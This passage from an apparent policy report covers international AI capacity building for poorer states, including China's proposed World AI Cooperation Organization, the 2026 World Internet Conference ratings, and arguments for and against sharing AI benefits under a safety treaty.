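China's September 2024 action plan on AI capacity building covered infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety, and promised ten workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (Gokce 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

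The founders include ten African and twelve Asian states, according to the Arabic news site Arab48, along with Russia, Brazil and others. Many poorer states without a seat in the institutes' network therefore have one in this organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organization's aim as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The Chinese state agency's report mentions no budget, ratification or completed project, so the signing is the main result to date.

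At the conference that followed, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) and InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) both report the offer, and InfoCom adds that China wants to work with regional bodies such as the African Union. If about 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each would get fewer than eight a year. That is too few to spread AI skills through an economy, but enough to staff an oversight office within two years if the courses taught the subjects its staff need, though neither report says how many of them will.

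India chose wider use of AI as the main theme of the New Delhi summit. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its closing declaration. The part most relevant to oversight is a planned "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. A small institute could save months by starting from it, but the declaration is voluntary, so no state has to contribute to the collection or teach anyone how to use it.

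Competition between these initiatives may help poorer states, which can accept training from China, evidence from the UN and test methods from the institutes. But taking part in several initiatives takes staff time. A ministry with two AI officials cannot send them to meetings in Shanghai, Geneva and New Delhi and also have them test chatbots.

### How the November 2026 ratings treat training and public tools

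The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a rare comparison of what governments provide, covering 24 countries as of 31 August 2026. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that began as an annual event backed by the Chinese government. Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public documents, then used the answers to rate the country on 22 indicators, each with five tiers from S (highest) to D.

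One indicator covers training and public tools. To reach tier A, a country must train people at home in AI safety or governance, support training for other countries, publish guidance and offer tools that others can use. Tier S also requires regular updates. A country that does everything except help others can reach only tier B.

The published totals imply that nine of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers. The indicator belongs to a group of four, which makes 96 ratings in all, and 41 per cent of these, or 39, were S or A. The other three indicators account for 14, 7 and 9 of them:

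39 − 14 − 7 − 9 = 9

At least nine governments support some training abroad. The criteria set no minimum size, and a programme counts if it "includes" governance, safety or ethics. A long course on building AI applications with one session on ethics could count the same as a year's training for inspectors, so the figure probably overstates the help available with oversight.

Countries did worse on sharing information about incidents. Only six had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses at home, and only seven for warning other countries and holding joint exercises, but 14 did well at participating in international bodies and standards work. Governments seem to find it easier to attend meetings than to set up offices to carry out what they discuss.

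The sample provides little evidence about the states that most need help. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and the other three are Egypt, Ethiopia and India, which has a large technology industry. The researchers chose countries partly for how much information was public, and they recorded "no" when they found no evidence. They could therefore tell whether a government had published a document or programme, but not whether it worked.

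The writing group also had an interest in the ratings, since it worked at Chinese institutions and China is one of the countries rated. But a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-led the programme, and outsiders can check a rating against the published rules. The group also did not combine the tiers into an overall ranking, which leaves less room to favour one country.

The World Internet Conference recommends judging capacity building by whether the recipient uses, maintains and updates the tools. It also calls for lasting technical support and materials in local languages. A small oversight office would need both.

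### Options for benefit sharing

Some researchers think a treaty should offer poorer states much more than training. Benefit sharing would give them a share of the goods, access or income that a technology yields. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three forms: the resources for developing AI (computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and part of the profits or tax revenue. The table applies some of their options to a safety treaty.

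| Benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Main danger | Use for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on cloud servers | Yes, at once | Reliance on one provider | Running tests |
| AI chips | No, though it can stop later sales | A state could pool them for banned training | Running tests at home |
| Access through a developer's interface | Yes, at once | The developer can change the terms | Testing what citizens use |
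| A copy of an openly released model | No | Anyone can remove the safeguards | Full testing, but only of that model |
| Money | Future payments only | The government may spend it on other things | Paying inspectors |

A state can use computing power for research, business or testing. States could pool it, as European governments pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise cloud time for chosen developers. But Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. Cheap cloud time would do little for them, and money for cables and electricity might help more.

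### The case that sharing would draw states into a treaty

All states gain if they all follow safety rules, but each may hope to gain more by ignoring them while the others comply. Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI's benefits conditional on compliance. They compare this with "Atoms for Peace", a 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related proposal that adds a penalty for states that don't comply. States would need a certificate of compliance, and to keep it they would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

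Sharing might also discourage a state from starting a risky programme of its own. Suppose that a medium-sized power could spend 6 units on a race to build the best AI, with a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100. Racing is worth 4 units on average:

0.10 × 100 − 6 = 4

A guaranteed share of the leader's gains worth 5 units would persuade a state to stay out of the race. If the state thought there was only an even chance that the leader would pay, the share would be worth 2.5 units to it, and it would race.

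The form of the benefit also matters, because sharing technology can make racing more attractive. If the leader shared technology that raised the other state's chance of winning to 20 per cent, racing would be worth 14 units to that state. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition that point to the same danger. Money carries less of this risk, unless the recipient spends it on chips.

The argument for paying states to stay out of the AI race applies best to countries that could plausibly compete. Paying a state with only a few servers achieves little, because it was never going to race. The danger in such a state is a hidden data centre, and paying for inspectors would reduce that danger more than providing cheap access to a chatbot.

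### Objections to benefit sharing

Sharing AI may spread the capabilities that a treaty is meant to contain. A state could use shared computing power to train a prohibited model, and wider access to powerful models could let criminals misuse them. This is a strong objection to transferring chips and unrestricted models, but a weak one to most help with oversight, except for some techniques for testing dangerous abilities.

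The fear of dependence is harder to answer, because a benefit that can be withdrawn to enforce a treaty is also dangerous to rely on. Whoever can cut off a state's cloud access to punish a violation could also do so in a trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state might break its promise after others had planned around it, or require recipients to use only its companies' cloud services. They note that technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol often came with intellectual property terms that kept recipients from adapting the technology.

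Drafters could limit the problem by letting only a treaty body suspend benefits, after it finds that the state has broken the rules, and by guaranteeing a year's notice. These steps would delay any suspension, making the threat of it somewhat less useful against a state already training a banned model. Help that teaches skills creates less dependence, since no foreign government can take back what an inspector has learned.

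The third objection is that donors mainly want customers. American officials have promoted access to American AI as a way to counter rivals' influence, and in 2024 the United States announced a partnership with $100 million for capacity building and wider access. A $1 billion digital programme for Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 included an innovation laboratory in Nairobi. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who receives AI's benefits.

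A donor's self-interest does not always harm the recipient. A donor that expects future sales may keep paying for longer than one motivated by generosity, and a clinic benefits from a good diagnostic tool whatever the seller's motive. Dennis and colleagues add that companies already sell AI in most countries, so aid to provide ordinary access may be redundant.

An AI company that trains a country's inspectors benefits if they miss problems with its products. The inspectors may learn to test those products only with the company's own software, and may hesitate to criticise the firm that pays for their next course. An AI treaty could let companies contribute to a common fund while leaving the states receiving the help to choose the teachers, tests and suppliers.
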